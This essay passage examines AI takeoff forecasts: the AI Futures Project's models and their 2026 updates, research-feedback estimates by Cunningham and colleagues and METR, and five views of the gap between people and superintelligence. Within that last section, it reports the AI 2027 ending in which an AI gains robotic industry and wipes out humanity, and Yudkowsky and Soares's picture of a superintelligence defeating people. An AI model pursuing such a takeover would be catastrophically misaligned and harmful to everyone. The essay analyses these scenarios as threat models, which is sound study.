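The 0.7 figure comes from the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The 1.2 figure is the median case in its newer model, from December 2025, if only research taste improves. In that case, software has to become about 16 times as efficient for research taste to double. By then, further improvements are about 2.4 times as hard to find. Doubled taste offsets a factor of two, so the next doubling takes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times as long.

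The project ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model. The full model also includes growing computing power and further gains from automated coding, which both shorten the time to a thousandfold speed-up, so 26 years is not the project's forecast.

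### From automated coding to superintelligence

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave two sets of probabilities for how soon superintelligence, as the project defines it, would follow automated coding. The first is the model's output with his settings, and the second is his overall judgement.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
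| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's estimates are higher than the model's mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Even so, he thinks the change is more likely than not to take more than a year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps a little more.

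The result depends most on how quickly AI gains research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, set this rate at 3.0 on the model's scale, while Lifland set it at 2.1. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that using his own value in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. But he told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied this rate, at least publicly. He later raised his value to 2.3 after seeing early results from an evaluation of research taste.

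The model is useful for showing which assumptions produce a fast change. Its probabilities are much less reliable, because many of the inputs are intuitive guesses, according to the project.

### What changed in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both had concluded that the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months in Kokotajlo's estimate and every four and a half in Lifland's.

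Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed about how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's median was a task that takes a person one year, while Lifland's was one that takes 125 years. The AI Futures Project reply shows that this 125-fold difference moves the predicted date by only 14 months. If the horizon doubled steadily every four and a half months, covering the difference would take about 31 months. The model's figure is lower because it assumes that the doublings speed up, which is one of the more disputed parts of the forecast.

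In August the AI Futures Project added a method that relies less on this assumption. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain over working without AI grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

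The starting figure is very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic reported an average speed-up of four times, while a METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low. Starting from 4 instead of 2 would bring the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 would delay it to May 2029. The date moves less than one might expect because the forecast assumes that the gain grows so quickly.

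A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The forecasters found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

The August update moved the expected dates slightly earlier but made very fast takeoffs (rapid moves from automated coding to superintelligence) less likely. The earlier model had left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after discovering a better method. The AI Futures Project also judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In late November, the August update was still the latest timelines forecast on the project's blog.

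All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which the forecasters don't want them to do. In July they published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments adopted it, superintelligence could arrive much later than forecast, and the delay wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

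Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. This would require a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms to increase the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Higher efficiency affects that rate in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. The total effect is

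difficulty effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research)

Each effect is the percentage change that a 1% increase produces. Suppose the difficulty effect is 0.4. If AI's help adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If it adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

They estimate that the total would pass 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has added about 9%. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so if the gains compound, 9% a point multiplies productivity by about 3.3 in a year. Reaching the 15% threshold would mean multiplying it by about 7.1.

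On this estimate the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. AI can still improve quickly because companies keep adding computing power, but progress would slow if they stopped. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which people tend to overestimate. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon. In a July note about the work published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

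AI may also be making the easier improvements first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up at first, but people still have to climb for the rest.

METR tested something similar with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave the task to six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000, enough for about a 4% gain at the human rate. AI agents had made only small contributions. This was a hard test, though, because the models started from a version people had already optimised heavily.

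### Five pictures of the gap

Writers who expect superintelligence describe very different things. In April 2023, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Financial Times* that the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, didn't convey how momentous such a system would be. He called it "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world.

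Hogarth wrote his description as a warning. It implies a large gap in mental ability, and possibly a difference in kind, since he thought such a machine might be beyond our understanding. It also includes the power to change the world, which a machine wouldn't get from intelligence alone. But he didn't estimate the size of the gap, and a machine could fit his whole description without being omnipotent.

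In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million such geniuses.

Amodei assumes a difference in degree, with much of the lead coming from speed and numbers. Part of the gap would be in knowledge, because people could learn what the geniuses discovered. The rest would be in mental ability, because teaching can't make anyone think ten times as fast. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects similar advantages on a larger scale. The systems he describes would be hundreds of times faster than people and could replace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. Amodei hopes that such machines will cure diseases, while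 Aguirre argues that nobody should build them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a superintelligence as an opponent that would defeat humanity by methods people can't foresee. They compare humanity to Aztecs who see a large ship arrive and don't know that its crew carry sticks that can kill from a distance. They expect the surprises to come from things people understand poorly, such as biology and the human mind.

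The guns are an example of a gap in equipment and knowledge, and the Aztecs could have learned to make them. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would keep finding new methods faster than people could learn about them, so they also assume a gap in mental ability, though not necessarily a difference in kind. Their comparison with an unknown weapon is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can think of how people would lose. It can't show that a winning method exists for every situation, or that the superintelligence would have the time and equipment to use it.

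*AI 2027* gives more weight to equipment. In its scenario, AI surpasses people in every field by December 2027, but in the ending where it wipes out humanity, it doesn't do so until 2030. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP that the AI spends 2028 and 2029 expanding industry, first by directing people and then with robots that build more robot factories. It needs power stations and chip factories that can run without humans. The gap in mental ability therefore opens about two years before the AI has the equipment to do without people.

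Genewein and colleagues doubt that there will be a single great change when human-level AI arrives. They think a series of changes may be more likely, as AI advances in one field after another. The first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, and superintelligence would lie further along the same continuous scale. They therefore assume a difference in degree. Their standard for superintelligence is high, since it must outperform tens of thousands of experts, but much of that lead could come from speed and numbers.

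Falling costs could cause some of these changes even if the best AI stopped improving. If computing costs keep falling fourfold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a project that costs $1 billion now would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. An ordinary household could then afford what only a few companies can afford today, though people might still need newer and more expensive systems to compete with one another.

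### Forecasts of slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric power did little for productivity until almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

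AI can advance quickly inside an AI company while hospitals and courts change slowly, so some of this disagreement is about what people are measuring. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly leave people far behind, because they expect people to keep using AI to extend their own abilities. The history of electricity can't settle that question, because a superintelligence, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the factory around it if the owners and the law allowed it.

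A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave later dates than the project's own, but the answers depended heavily on the question. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations to become fully automatable. Machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't considered the two questions together.

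Users of public forecasting sites expected AGI much sooner. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from two of these sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The project concluded that experts are far from a consensus and that most don't seem to have thought much about the question.

The medians don't show how uncertain the project's forecasters are. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the arrival of an automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after 2085.
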